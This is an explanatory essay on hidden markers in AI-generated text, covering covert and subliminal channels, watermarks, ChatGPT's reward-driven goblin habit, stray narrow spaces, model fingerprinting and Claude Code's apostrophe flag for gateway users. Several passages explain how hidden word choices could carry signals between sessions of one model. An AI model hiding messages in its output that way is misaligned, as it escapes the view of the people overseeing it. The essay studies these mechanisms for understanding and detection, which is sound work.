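# Hidden markers in AI-generated text and whether they can carry signals between sessions

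## Markers, identifiers and channels between sessions

Chatbot users sometimes notice the same unusual symbol in unrelated conversations. For example, a user might ask for a recipe in one chat and for help with a tax form in another, and find a small lozenge (◊) in both replies. The language model that writes the replies might have picked up the habit of using it during training. The company that runs the chatbot might have added it to trace its text, or the user might have asked for it months ago and forgotten. It might also carry a message to a person or to a later conversation.

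A marker is any recurring feature of a text that someone can pick out and count, such as a symbol, a word, an invisible character code, or a statistical pattern too faint to see in a single sentence. An identifier is a marker that shows where the text came from, for instance which model wrote it or which account asked for it. A channel is a path by which the state of one conversation, such as what the user asked or what the model found in a file, changes what a reader or a model in a later conversation can know or do. The lozenge is a marker whatever its cause, but whether it is also an identifier or part of a channel depends on how the text is produced and where it goes afterwards.

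### How the same symbol turns up twice

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a single character. Lin (2026) describes the process in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. The model uses the text so far to give every possible next token a probability, and a separate rule, called the decoding policy, picks one. The policy may always pick the most likely token, or it may draw at random according to these probabilities, so that a token with a probability of 2% is picked about one time in fifty. The new token is added to the text, and the process repeats.

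The probabilities come from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and which stay fixed while people use the model. Companies usually train a model on a huge body of text and then fine-tune it, for example on people's ratings of its answers. Lin stresses that fine-tuning adds "new regularities and avoidance patterns" to the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so it can't be detached like a filter. If one of those regularities makes the lozenge slightly more likely at the end of a paragraph, it does so in every chat with that model.

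A marker that is unlikely at any one paragraph break can still be likely to appear by chance somewhere in a long chat. If the lozenge has a 2% chance of appearing at each break, independently, and a chat has fifty breaks, the chance of at least one lozenge is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A reader with three such chats has about a one in four chance of finding it in all three. A marker's base rate is how often it appears when nobody is signalling anything, and people are poor at guessing it from memory.

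So the three chats could share a symbol without any contact between them, and by default they have none. With fixed weights, a conversation doesn't change the model, and the model can use only the text in its current input. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tells developers that each text generation request is "independent and stateless". Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the company's model Claude, describes the same arrangement, in which the developer's program sends the full conversation history with every new message. This resending makes a chat feel continuous. Earlier replies in the history need not come from Claude, since a developer can write them by hand.

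Both companies can also store the conversation history on their own servers. OpenAI keeps responses for 30 days by default, but its stored conversations have no such limit, so a developer can resume one from another device or job. Anthropic's equivalent, still in beta, expires five minutes after the last request. Developers then have to resend less text, but the model itself gains no memory, and OpenAI still bills all the earlier text in a chain of responses as new input.

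A session is one conversation or request, and the model does not see its contents later unless something reintroduces them. Lin finds that some people wrongly believe the model learns from their chats, while others wrongly conclude that nothing carries over because the model is stateless. "Stateless" describes only the weights. The product around the model may keep logs, user profiles and documents, and may insert pieces of them into later prompts.

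### Five routes into a later session

Text from one session can reach another in these ways:

- Pasting: a user, or a program acting for the user, copies part of an old session into a new one.
- Product memory: the chatbot service saves notes or whole chats and puts relevant parts into later prompts.
- Files and code: a session writes a document, a log entry or a comment in a program, and a later session opens it.
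- Web retrieval: somebody publishes the text, and a later session's search tool fetches the page.
- Training: a company includes the text in the training data of a later model, whose weights absorb some of it.

Product memory is easy to overlook because many people have it without asking for it. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, memory is on by default for individual plans. Claude saves notes by topic during a chat, so a detail from one conversation can turn up in the next. On paid plans, it can also search old chats. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail among the things that may shape a reply. In both products, a saved memory can remain after the original chat is deleted, so a reader who once told the chatbot to decorate its paragraphs may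 still see lozenge symbols in new replies.

The private modes differ in how they close this route. Claude leaves incognito chats out of its memory and out of later searches. A temporary chat in ChatGPT also creates no memories, but the user chooses at the start whether it may use existing ones, so old text can still enter the chat. ChatGPT can also show the sources behind a personalised reply, but OpenAI warns that this list may not include every factor, so an empty list does not prove that no earlier text influenced the reply.

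Text from a chat that is used for training can affect only a later model, and it is mixed with an enormous amount of other training text. If the model was the same on Monday and Tuesday, training on Monday's chat cannot explain why a lozenge appeared on both days. OpenAI may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models when the user has left the relevant setting on. By default, it does not train on chats from business and education workspaces, and it does not train on what developers send through its programming interface unless they agree.

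A route between sessions is a channel only if what passes through it depends on what happened in the earlier session. Product memory might copy the lozenge faithfully from every chat into the next, but if the lozenge appears regardless of what happened in a chat, it carries no information about that chat to the later session.

### Cues and signals

A marker can be informative even if no one meant it to be. Biologists distinguish cues from signals, a distinction John Maynard Smith and David Harper made precise in their 2003 book on animal signals. A deer's limp is a cue because it gives a wolf useful information but did not evolve to inform wolves. A signal alters the behaviour of others, evolved because of that effect, and works because the receivers' response has evolved too. An alarm call is a signal if the calling and the fleeing evolved in response to each other.

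The definition applies to generated text if "evolved" also covers what people design and what training selects. If the lozenge appeared mostly in chats about mathematics, because the mathematical writing in the training data was full of such symbols, someone who saw only the last line of a reply could make a fair guess at its subject. The lozenge would then be a cue to the subject, but it would be a signal only if it were there because it indicates the subject.

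The biologists' definition of a signal doesn't depend on minds, which makes it useful for language models, where an argument about what the system "meant" may never be settled. Under this definition, whether a marker is a signal depends on its history, specifically what put it there and what has kept it there.

### Channels that nobody built as channels

Computer security researchers have long studied how information leaks through things meant for other purposes. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) described a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure it cannot pass the data back to the program's owner. Lampson began by requiring that the program be memoryless, meaning that it cannot keep information from one call to the next, a requirement that a language model with fixed weights meets.

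Most of the leaks on Lampson's list are still possible under that requirement. The program can write a file for its owner to collect. It can create a temporary file, and the owner can check at intervals whether it exists. It can vary the bill, since the owner must get a copy. Lampson thought a strict format could cut this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but that eliminating it would take more drastic measures. The program can also make the computer run faster or slower in a pattern that another program detects. Lampson introduced the term covert channels for paths like this last one, "not intended for information transfer at all". Later writers widened the term to include the hidden use of files and other storage.

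The bill is the closest match to a chatbot's reply, because both are legitimate outputs that have to reach a reader and leave some small choices open.

In a 1984 paper, Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories posed a cryptographic problem that he called the prisoners' problem. Two accomplices in separate cells need to plan an escape. The warden lets them write to each other, but only through his own agents and only if he can read every word, so they have to hide a second message inside an innocent-looking one. Simmons called the hidden path a subliminal channel.

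*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) reduces the idea to a single bit. The sender has two secret encryption keys, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. The keys turn the same message into different ciphertexts, but the warden's decryption key turns either one back into that message. The warden decrypts the ciphertext, finds the text he expected and passes it on. The receiver, who also knows both secret keys, encrypts the message with each and sees which result matches the ciphertext that arrived. This reveals which key the sender chose, and so the bit. Simmons notes that the warden is technically right to believe that the message hides nothing.

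Simmons then found that digital signatures, the codes that prove who sent a document, can hide much longer messages. One scheme, by Taher Elgamal, uses a new random number for each signature. The sender uses the hidden message in place of this number, and a receiver who shares the signing secret can recover it from the signature. The signature still passes every public check. In this scheme, the hidden channel can carry as much information as the open one.

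At many points in a generated reply, several tokens would do equally well, and the decoding policy often chooses among them at random. Anyone who controls that choice can use it to encode information while the reply still reads normally. A preference for "begin" over "start" would be much harder to spot than a visible lozenge.

Steganography and watermarking can both work by biasing the choice between equally good words, and a casual reader may notice neither, but they have different purposes. Steganography hides the existence of a message, whereas encryption only stops an observer from reading it. A watermark is a pattern that someone adds to generated text to detect its origin later, usually with a secret key. Steganography has failed once an observer suspects a message, but a company can announce its watermark publicly and lose little as long as the key stays private. Steganography usually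 carries a message such as a prisoner's plan, while a watermark, such as the statistical one in Claude's text, indicates where the text came from.

### How much a marker can carry

Information theory puts a number on the difference between a symbol that is merely present and one that informs. Let S be the hidden state of a session, either 0 or 1 with equal chance. It might be 1 if the user uploaded a file and 0 if not. Let M record whether the lozenge appears in the reply. The mutual information between them is

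I(S; M) = H(M) − H(M | S).

H(M) is the entropy of M, the uncertainty about whether the lozenge will appear. H(M | S) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who already knows the state. Both are in bits. For an event with probability p the entropy is

H₂(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)),

which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. The mutual information is the part of the lozenge's unpredictability that the state accounts for, and it equals what a reader learns about the state, on average, by looking for the lozenge.

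| How the lozenge behaves | Chance of lozenge if S = 0 | Chance of lozenge if S = 1 | H(M) | H(M given S) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always there | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Comes and goes regardless of the state | 30% | 30% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 bits |
| Tracks the state perfectly | 0% | 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Tracks the state 90% of the time | 10% | 90% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 bits |
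| Rare, but only ever in state 1 | 0% | 20% | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.11 bits |

A lozenge that appears at random in 30% of replies carries no information, because whether it appears doesn't depend on the state it would signal. It looks more like a code than a lozenge that is always there, since it seems to switch on and off.

The 90% case is the standard textbook example of a noisy channel. MacKay (2003), in *Introduction to Information Theory*, takes a disk drive that flips one bit in ten and calculates its capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry data with arbitrarily few errors, as 1 − H₂(0.1), or about 0.53 bits per bit stored. Roweis (2005), in *Channel Capacity*, shows that equally likely inputs reach this maximum, so the same figure is the mutual information here. It is this low for a marker that is right nine times in ten because a reader without the marker would still guess right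 half the time, and a reader with it doesn't know which tenth of the cases is wrong.

MacKay's disk drive is also a good model for sessions because it sends information to the same place at a later time.

The last row is closer to what people report, which is that odd symbols appear occasionally. If the lozenge appears, the state was certainly 1. If it doesn't, the probability of state 1 falls only from 50% to about 44%. Because the lozenge is usually absent, it provides an average of just 0.11 bits of information. A marker like this could still be a real channel, even though it would be nearly useless for working out the state in any one session.

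Repetition also makes weak channels more reliable. In MacKay's example, writing each bit three times and taking a majority vote cuts the error rate from 10% to about 3%, and some sixty copies cut it to one in a quadrillion. Lampson made the same point about programs that signal by slowing down a computer, noting that a suitable code will transmit data through any effect larger than zero. A long reply contains hundreds of word choices, so a hidden pattern could still carry a signal even if each instance of it is faint. However, MacKay's figures assume that errors are independent, which may well not be true of a model's habits.

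A lozenge that appears in everything a model writes can still identify that model. Suppose two models are equally likely to have written a text, and one always uses the lozenge while the other never does. Checking for the lozenge then gives one full bit of information about which model wrote the text. It gives no information about what happened in the session, such as whether the user uploaded a file or a test failed, because each model's use of the lozenge is the same in every session.

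A single hidden symbol also cannot identify a user. Picking one account out of a million takes about 20 bits, and a mark that is either present or absent carries at most one. An account identifier needs a larger pattern, with enough variations to give each account its own. Such a pattern varies between sessions, and anyone who can read it can learn which account was used, so it is also a channel to that reader. This does not mean that a later session can read the pattern, or would act differently if it could.

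Mutual information measures dependence but doesn't identify its cause. The lozenge that appears with mathematics has high mutual information with it, but is only a cue. Testing whether a marker responds to the state of a session, and whether anything responds to the marker, requires experiments that change one and observe the other.

### Who might intend a marker

The company that provides the model has the most ways to place a hidden marker. It controls the training, the instructions that precede every chat, the decoding policy and any software that edits the reply before the user sees it. A marker added by that software need not have passed through the model, so asking the chatbot about it would be pointless. Companies also have an ordinary motive for adding markers, which is to recognise their own text or trace misuse of their service.

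Users can also add markers, sometimes without remembering that they did. A line in their custom instructions, a saved memory, or a template they paste every morning can reach many chats. Users can also add a marker on purpose, by asking one session to write a symbol and copying it into another.

The model itself would be the author only if its choice to write the lozenge depended on what a later reader will do with it. This is a deliberately thin sense of "intend". Lin would reserve words like belief, desire and intention for carefully specified functional roles, and this one can at least be checked. The model would also need a state to report and a code that the reader shares. Simmons's prisoners must agree on their keys beforehand, but two sessions of the same model run on the same weights, so both can use any convention learned in training without ever having been in contact. They would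 still need one of the five routes to carry the text.

Training can also produce a signal that no person or model intended. Suppose a company trains a model on large software projects, where many sessions work on the same files in turn, and rewards it when the whole project succeeds. Some sessions happen to leave an odd character beside unfinished code. Later sessions that happen to treat the character as a warning do better work, so the reward goes up and training strengthens both habits. After enough rounds, the character is a signal by Maynard Smith and Harper's definition, because it changes what the receiver does, it persists because of that effect, and the receiver's response has developed along with it. Other accidents of training, such as ChatGPT's habit of bringing up goblins, can look just as strange, but a habit can spread through a model's text without any later session using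 it.

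## Goblins and narrow spaces in ChatGPT's text

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. Staff began checking its replies for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked them to include those words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words mostly appeared in metaphors, in replies about other subjects.

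A 175% rise means 2.75 times the earlier rate, but OpenAI didn't find the numbers alarming at the time. The timing was only weak evidence that the new model had caused the rise, because a game or meme that got people everywhere writing about goblins that month could have had the same effect.

### The Nerdy personality

A few months later, with GPT-5.4, mentions of goblins became much more common, and OpenAI looked at which chats they came from. ChatGPT let users choose a personality. One option, Nerdy, placed an instruction before the chat to, among other things, "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions.

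Nerdy replies contained 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 27 times the 2.5% they would have contained if the mentions had been spread evenly across all replies. Goblin mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy replies as in other replies. For example, if 40,000 replies contained 300 goblin mentions, the 1,000 Nerdy replies would have 200 of them and the other 39,000 replies would have 100.

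OpenAI took the clustering of goblins under the nerdy personality as evidence against an internet trend, which should have reached users of every personality. But people who pick a nerdy chatbot may also be people who ask about fantasy games. The personality's instruction also asks for playful language, which could account for much of the clustering. Neither possibility explains why mentions of goblins kept increasing from one model to the next.

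Because of the clustering, the word "goblin" carried information about the session. The odds were two to one that a random goblin mention came from a session where the user had selected Nerdy. But the word only carried information about that setting, which the user had picked from a menu.

### A reward for creatures

OpenAI suspected that its reinforcement learning was the cause. In this kind of training, the model writes many replies, a scoring system rates them, and the training adjusts the model's weights to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI used its coding tool, Codex, to compare training replies that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same task that didn't. The score designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to be higher for replies with either word in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

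The replies answered the same tasks, so neither an internet trend nor a taste for fantasy games among Nerdy users can explain the difference in scores. The link between goblins and scores is still only a correlation, because a reply with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways too, and OpenAI doesn't report swapping the goblin for a duller word and scoring the reply again. This hardly matters for the growth of the habit, since training strengthens whatever the high-scoring replies have in common, including words that merely accompany the style.

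The reward also explains most of the goblins without a hidden message. As OpenAI describes it, the score favoured a style of writing and gave no credit for what a later reader learned from the word "goblin". Under the biologists' definition, the word would be a signal only if training had kept it because it informed someone.

### How the habit spread

The reward applied only when the Nerdy instruction was present, yet goblins also appeared without it. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training in samples with and without the instruction, and they rose by nearly the same proportion in both. This would make sense if both kinds of reply draw on the same weights. A passing internet trend would have no obvious way into these samples, because the model wrote them during training. The parallel rise also fits poorly with the idea that "goblin" was becoming a code for the Nerdy setting, since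 the word should then have become more closely tied to that setting.

OpenAI thinks that a feedback loop then spread the habit further:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded replies happen to contain a distinctive word.
3. The model produces the word more often in later training replies.
4. OpenAI uses some of those replies as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the text it is given.
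5. The word becomes more likely still.

The evidence for the first three steps is the reward audit and the rising counts. For the fourth, OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data of its next model, GPT-5.5, and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) independently supports the last step, with evidence that fine-tuning on a model's text can pass on its habits. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model called Qwen, one on replies from Meta's Llama and the other on replies from Google's Gemma. A classifier, a program trained to sort texts by source, could then tell the two copies' replies apart 98.9% of the time.

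OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's replies. OpenAI never offered Nerdy with GPT-5.5, but the model mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did even without Nerdy. The Nerdy instruction can't have caused that, so the habit must have been in the weights. It is less clear how much of it came from the reward and how much from the fine-tuning examples, because GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause.

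OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. The most direct test of its explanation would be a model trained entirely after those changes, but the April 2026 post was too early to include one. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI instead added an instruction to Codex. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction banned talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without this instruction, so outsiders can see the habit, though they can't inspect the reward.

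Step four of the loop uses one of the five routes between sessions, since text from some sessions becomes training data for a later model. But OpenAI found a general tendency to mention creatures in that model, and no sign that the goblins carried information about what had happened in any particular earlier session. OpenAI didn't test whether goblins varied with some other hidden state or changed how a later session behaved. It had little reason to, because the reward and the loop already explain the pattern it measured.

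### A space that looks like any other

A year before the goblin post, OpenAI had also blamed reinforcement learning for an easily missed marker, the narrow no-break space. In April 2025, the company Rumi Technologies reported that OpenAI's models o3 and o4-mini were putting these spaces into longer texts such as essays. Unicode, the standard that numbers computer characters, lists the narrow no-break space as U+202F and the ordinary space as U+0020, so software can tell the two apart even where they look alike on the screen. Rumi described the narrow spaces as a watermark and did not find them in the older GPT-4o.

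*Unseen Marks*, a commentary by the technology analyst firm Aragon Research, reports that OpenAI told Rumi the narrow spaces were not a watermark, only a "quirk of large-scale reinforcement learning". Aragon Research was not convinced, partly because the characters appeared in a systematic pattern. But habits learned in training are systematic too, so the pattern needs closer examination.

A no-break space keeps two things that belong together, such as a number and its unit, on the same line. Readers of Rumi's report on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, noticed that the spaces in its examples fell between such pairs. The thread, *New ChatGPT Models Seem to Leave Watermarks on Text* (2025), mentions "FY 2025", "$8.7 billion" and "Title I". One commenter had often typed no-break spaces in such places by hand. A model could have learned the practice from carefully typeset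 documents, although nobody in the thread could show that it had.

If the narrow space appears wherever this typesetting rule calls for it, anyone can predict its position from the visible words, so it carries no information about the user or the session. To carry such information, the text would need narrow spaces in some of the eligible places and ordinary spaces in others. An essay with twenty such places could then hold about enough bits for an account identifier. The examples in the thread don't show whether the spaces varied in this way. Someone would have to compare replies to the same request from several accounts.

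Another commenter got rid of the characters by asking ChatGPT to remove them. Such a request would not affect a program that swapped the spaces after the model had finished writing, so if asking works, the characters probably come from the tokens the model generates. OpenAI could still have deliberately trained the model to produce them, but a watermark would be of little use if any user could turn it off by asking.

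The characters came back with GPT-5. A user named Patrik complained on OpenAI's developer forum that some Mac apps displayed them at about a fifth of the normal width, which made text hard to read. The character also began to appear in old chats that had never contained it. The model had nothing to copy from the earlier text in those chats, which suggests that the model or the software around it had changed. Patrik also found that OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, has a single token for the character, so training can make it more likely in the same way as a common word.

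Patrik saw the narrow spaces in headings, table headers and sometimes ordinary prose. Typesetting explains the spaces in these places less well than it explains the one in "$8.7 billion". Other users confirmed the problem and guessed that the character had got into the training data by mistake. One had worked around it by forbidding the character in the prompt. Patrik asked OpenAI whether the substitution was intentional, but the thread contains only users' guesses.

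Some writers remain suspicious. In *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, the software engineer Goedecke (2026) is "pretty sure" that OpenAI and Anthropic both sometimes use Unicode tricks, partly because a code editor has flagged unusual spaces in text pasted from ChatGPT. That shows the characters exist, which nobody disputes. Goedecke accepts that OpenAI's explanation is "certainly possible" and isn't sure that either company uses such characters as a watermark. Anthropic says that the watermark it uses in Claude's text adds no hidden characters. But the suspicion isn't far-fetched, because Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, once used lookalike characters to flag certain users.

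The quirk explanation is more likely, given where the characters first appeared and that users can turn them off by asking, but it lacks the measurements behind the goblin account. When OpenAI called the characters a quirk, it did not identify any reward that favoured the narrow space. It also gave no count of the character in the training data, no comparison between settings, and no figures from before and after a fix.

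### Recognising a model by its habits

A habit that nobody intended can help a reader work out which model wrote a text. *Your dashes suggest which model you're copy-pasting from* describes a small test in which Keleher asked 17 models the same five questions several times and counted the dashes. All 62 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's dashes were long dashes with a space on each side. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick both used only the shorter en dash, also with spaces, and Keleher concluded that dashes alone can't identify most models.

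In each reply, Claude Opus 4.7 seemed to settle at random on long dashes with or without spaces, and then stick to that style. The first dash becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one. This explains the consistency more simply than a code with two values, which is how the pattern could look to a user with several chats open.

Such counts exist for only some models. The 2026 review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* found only three user comments about the habits of xAI's Grok 4.7 and no comparable test of the current version of ByteDance's Doubao.

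Classifiers do much better than a count of dashes because they combine many faint patterns. Scientific American describes an earlier example of this approach, the Delta method, which John Burrows introduced in 2001. It compares how often texts use common words such as "and" and "of" to judge whether they have the same author. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on 10,000 replies from each of five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and tested it on replies that were not in the training data. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler classifier on eight model families, with 799 prompts.

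| What the classifier had to sort | Study | Chance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replies from five chat models | Sun and colleagues | 20% | 97.1% |
| The same replies with the words shuffled | Sun and colleagues | 20% | 88.9% |
| Only the formatting of those replies | Sun and colleagues | 20% | 73.1% |
| Full replies from four sizes of one Qwen model | Sun and colleagues | 25% | 59.8% |
| Full replies from eight model families | Modarres and colleagues | 12.5% | 81.4% |
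| Those replies without formatting, punctuation, symbols, capitals, or their first and last words | Modarres and colleagues | 12.5% | 67.0% |
| Those replies after a full paraphrase and the same stripping | Modarres and colleagues | 12.5% | 55.9% |

The two studies used different models and amounts of training text, so the lower figures in the second don't show that models have grown more alike. In both studies, much of the fingerprint lies in ordinary word choice, so deleting every lozenge, dash and odd space would leave most of it in place. Sun and colleagues found that "certainly" and "overall" pointed to ChatGPT, while "according to" and "based on" pointed to Claude. They could barely distinguish replies from one model under different decoding policies, which suggests that the habits come mainly from the weights.

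Accuracy falls when the task leaves a model few choices. Modarres and colleagues identified the right family for 95% of replies that gave an argument or advice, but for only 36% when the task was to rewrite a text. *Beyond Via* (2026) likewise reports about 60% accuracy for four models that had polished academic abstracts, where chance is 25%. Short texts are also difficult. Modarres and colleagues reached at most about 27% with 50 words of paraphrased and stripped text.

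Language models can also recognise these fingerprints, at least roughly. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026), a study of political analyses written by several models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly attributed 79% of the texts by Claude without labelled examples. It did better on texts by Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 97%, so the Claude result need not reflect any special ability to recognise itself. A later session could therefore sometimes infer which model wrote a passage even if nobody had planted a mark in it.

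All these accuracy figures assume that the true author is on the classifier's list. When Sun and colleagues trained the classifier without Grok and tested it on Grok's replies, it attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues, which lowered the accuracy of telling the two apart from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance is 50%. A text full of ChatGPT's habits may therefore come from another model trained on ChatGPT's output.

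A model's habits can't be used to identify an account, because everyone who uses the model gets the same ones. A company that wants to flag particular users has to make the text depend on who they are, as Anthropic did with an apostrophe in Claude Code.

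## The apostrophe that flagged users in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for programmers, runs on the user's own computer, where it can read files and run commands. Each request it sends to the model includes a system prompt, which is background text that the user doesn't normally see. One line of the system prompt gives the date: "Today's date is 2026-06-30." For about three months in 2026, Claude Code could change the apostrophe in "Today's" and the hyphens in the date, depending on how the user had set up the computer.

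Ordinary software made these changes before the prompt reached the model. The marker was therefore in Claude's input, and Claude did not write it. It was a signal in the biologists' sense, because someone designed it to inform a reader, in this case Anthropic.

### What the sentence encoded

*Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, by the web developer Thereallo, includes a readable version of the code. The code first checks the setting that tells Claude Code where to send its requests. If the setting is empty or contains Anthropic's address, the code leaves the date line unchanged. Otherwise, the requests go to a gateway, a server between the user and the model. Schmalbach notes in *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers* that this could be a company's internal gateway, a program on the user's own machine or a reseller of access to Claude.

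For users with a gateway, the code made three checks:

1. whether the computer's time zone was Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi
2. whether the gateway's address was on a hidden list of domains
3. whether the address contained a keyword from a second hidden list, mostly names of Chinese AI labs.

If the time zone matched, the code wrote the date with slashes instead of hyphens. The other two results determined which apostrophe it used. The example addresses below show what the code would have done with each kind of match.

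| What the gateway's address matched | Example | Character in "Today's" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither list | gateway.example.com | Straight apostrophe (U+0027) |
| Domain list only | baidu.com | Right single quotation mark (U+2019) |
| Keyword list only | deepseek.example.com | Modifier letter apostrophe (U+02BC) |
| Both lists | moonshot.ai | Modifier letter prime (U+02B9) |

The domain list had 147 entries, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic回应Claude Code暗藏代码检测中国用户* (2026). They included large Chinese companies and many resellers. One entry, "cn", matched every address ending in .cn. The keyword list had eleven entries, including "minimax" and the same name spelled backwards.

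The checks were crude. A keyword could match any part of the address, so an unrelated company's server named "team01ai" would have matched the entry "01ai". The time-zone check compared only the names of time zones, so it would not have flagged a laptop set to Hong Kong time, even though Hong Kong and Shanghai have the same time.

Four apostrophes and two date formats make eight versions of the sentence, so one sentence could carry at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. That is just enough for the answers to three yes-or-no checks, and each combination of answers had its own version. The code used no randomness, so a reader who knew the answers could predict the sentence perfectly. In the notation used earlier, H(M | S) was zero, so the mutual information equaled the entropy of the sentence.

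The average would reach 3 bits only if all eight versions were equally common, and they can't have been. Thereallo expected the code to stay inactive for most users. If 97% of prompts had the plain sentence and the other seven versions shared the remaining 3% equally, the average would be about 0.28 bits per prompt, but a prompt with slashes and an unusual apostrophe would still reveal all three answers. The plain sentence was also ambiguous, because it could come from a user with no gateway or from one whose gateway and time zone had passed all three checks.

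Eight versions are far too few to identify an account, but every request to Claude is billed to one, so Anthropic could attach the flag to that account. The code Thereallo published also shows that when Claude Code had the user's email address, it included the address, unencoded, in the same block of background text.

### Who could read it

The user was unlikely to notice the marker, since the sentence was in the system prompt and the apostrophes look almost the same in most programming fonts. The gateway's operator received the whole prompt and could have read or changed the marker. Anthropic could read it only if the gateway forwarded the prompt to Claude. If a programmer used Claude Code with another company's model, Claude Code would have altered the sentence in the same way, but the marker would have gone to that company.

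Anthropic had reason to look for forwarding, because it doesn't offer Claude in China and an underground trade has developed to get around the restriction. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* describes "transfer stations", businesses that buy access outside China and redistribute it to customers inside. Some sellers offered subscriptions that can cost $100 a month for as little as $12, according to Washington Post reporting cited in *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance* (Belanger, 2026).

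When a customer goes through a transfer station, Anthropic sees the station's account and the location of its server. The prompt's date line came from the customer's own computer, so it could reveal the customer's time zone and whether the gateway was on a list. A reseller can delete an extra data field without harming its service, but the model needs the prompt, so the reseller has to pass it on, just as the bill has to get through in Lampson's confinement problem.

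Claude also received the altered characters and could in principle have treated flagged prompts differently. The published code doesn't show whether it did, because it covers only the sender's side. If Claude copied the date format with slashes into a file, a later session that read the file could also find a trace of the user's time zone. This would be a poor cue, because many people write dates with slashes anyway.

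The slashes were much stronger evidence in the date line, because a program filled in the same template every time and the line had none of the natural variation of ordinary writing. For the same reason, a curly apostrophe (U+2019) in that line meant that the gateway was on the domain list, although it would mean very little in a chatbot's reply because word processors insert the character all the time.

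### Who found it

A Reddit user called LegitMichel777 noticed that Claude Code turned off its Remote Control feature when a proxy was in use. According to Kocpc's *Claude Code Found to Have Hidden Chinese User Detection Mechanism*, which relays a report by Cybernews, this led the user to take the program apart, and in doing so they found the hidden check. IT之家 dates the resulting Reddit post to 30 June 2026.

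Thereallo examined the same version, 2.1.196, which carried a signature dated 29 June, so the two posts can't have been far apart. News outlets have since disagreed about whom to credit. Belanger, writing for Ars Technica, names only Thereallo. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* says LegitMichel777 exposed the feature first. *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码* (屠, 2026) traces the affair first to a Reddit developer and further down to Thereallo.

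The Reddit post probably came first. *Did Anthropic secretly monitor Chinese Claude Code users?* (2026) also says that the allegation began on Reddit, and Thereallo describes a privacy inspection without claiming to have been first. Belanger's article may also have mixed up the two people. It attributes "serious breach of user trust" to the researcher it credits, but the phrase isn't in Thereallo's post. The Decoder quotes LegitMichel777 calling the practice "a fundamental violation of user trust".

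For the technical finding, it matters more that several people could check it. A report on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, confirmed the mechanism in versions 2.1.193, 2.1.195 and 2.1.196. Every Claude Code user already had a copy of the program, so anyone with the skill could look for the same functions.

Anthropic had made this a little harder by scrambling the two lists. The program combined each character's number with 91 using XOR, an operation that undoes itself when repeated, and stored the result in a standard text encoding. The entry "cn", for example, becomes "85" before it is encoded. This hides the names from someone who searches the program for "baidu" or "deepseek", but someone who reads the code can recover them, because it contains both the number 91 and the unscrambling function.

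Thereallo found this by reading the code, since the developer's own computer used Anthropic's normal address and would have sent the plain sentence. The code is better evidence than intercepted prompts would have been, because it listed every version along with the condition that produced it. With prompts alone, an observer would have had to guess what the odd apostrophes had in common, and might never have seen the rarest version.

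### Anthropic's explanation

Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, responded on X within a day. AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026), a Reuters report, dates the response to 30 June and quotes it describing the feature as "an experiment we launched in March". Shihipar said it was meant to prevent unauthorised resellers from abusing accounts and to protect against distillation, which here means training a rival model on Claude's output. He said the team had since introduced stronger protections and had "actually been meaning to take this down for a while".

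Shihipar remembered the experiment starting in March, but LegitMichel777 traced the code back to version 2.1.91, which Anthropic released on 2 April. The experiment therefore either began in some other form in March or reached users slightly later than Shihipar remembered.

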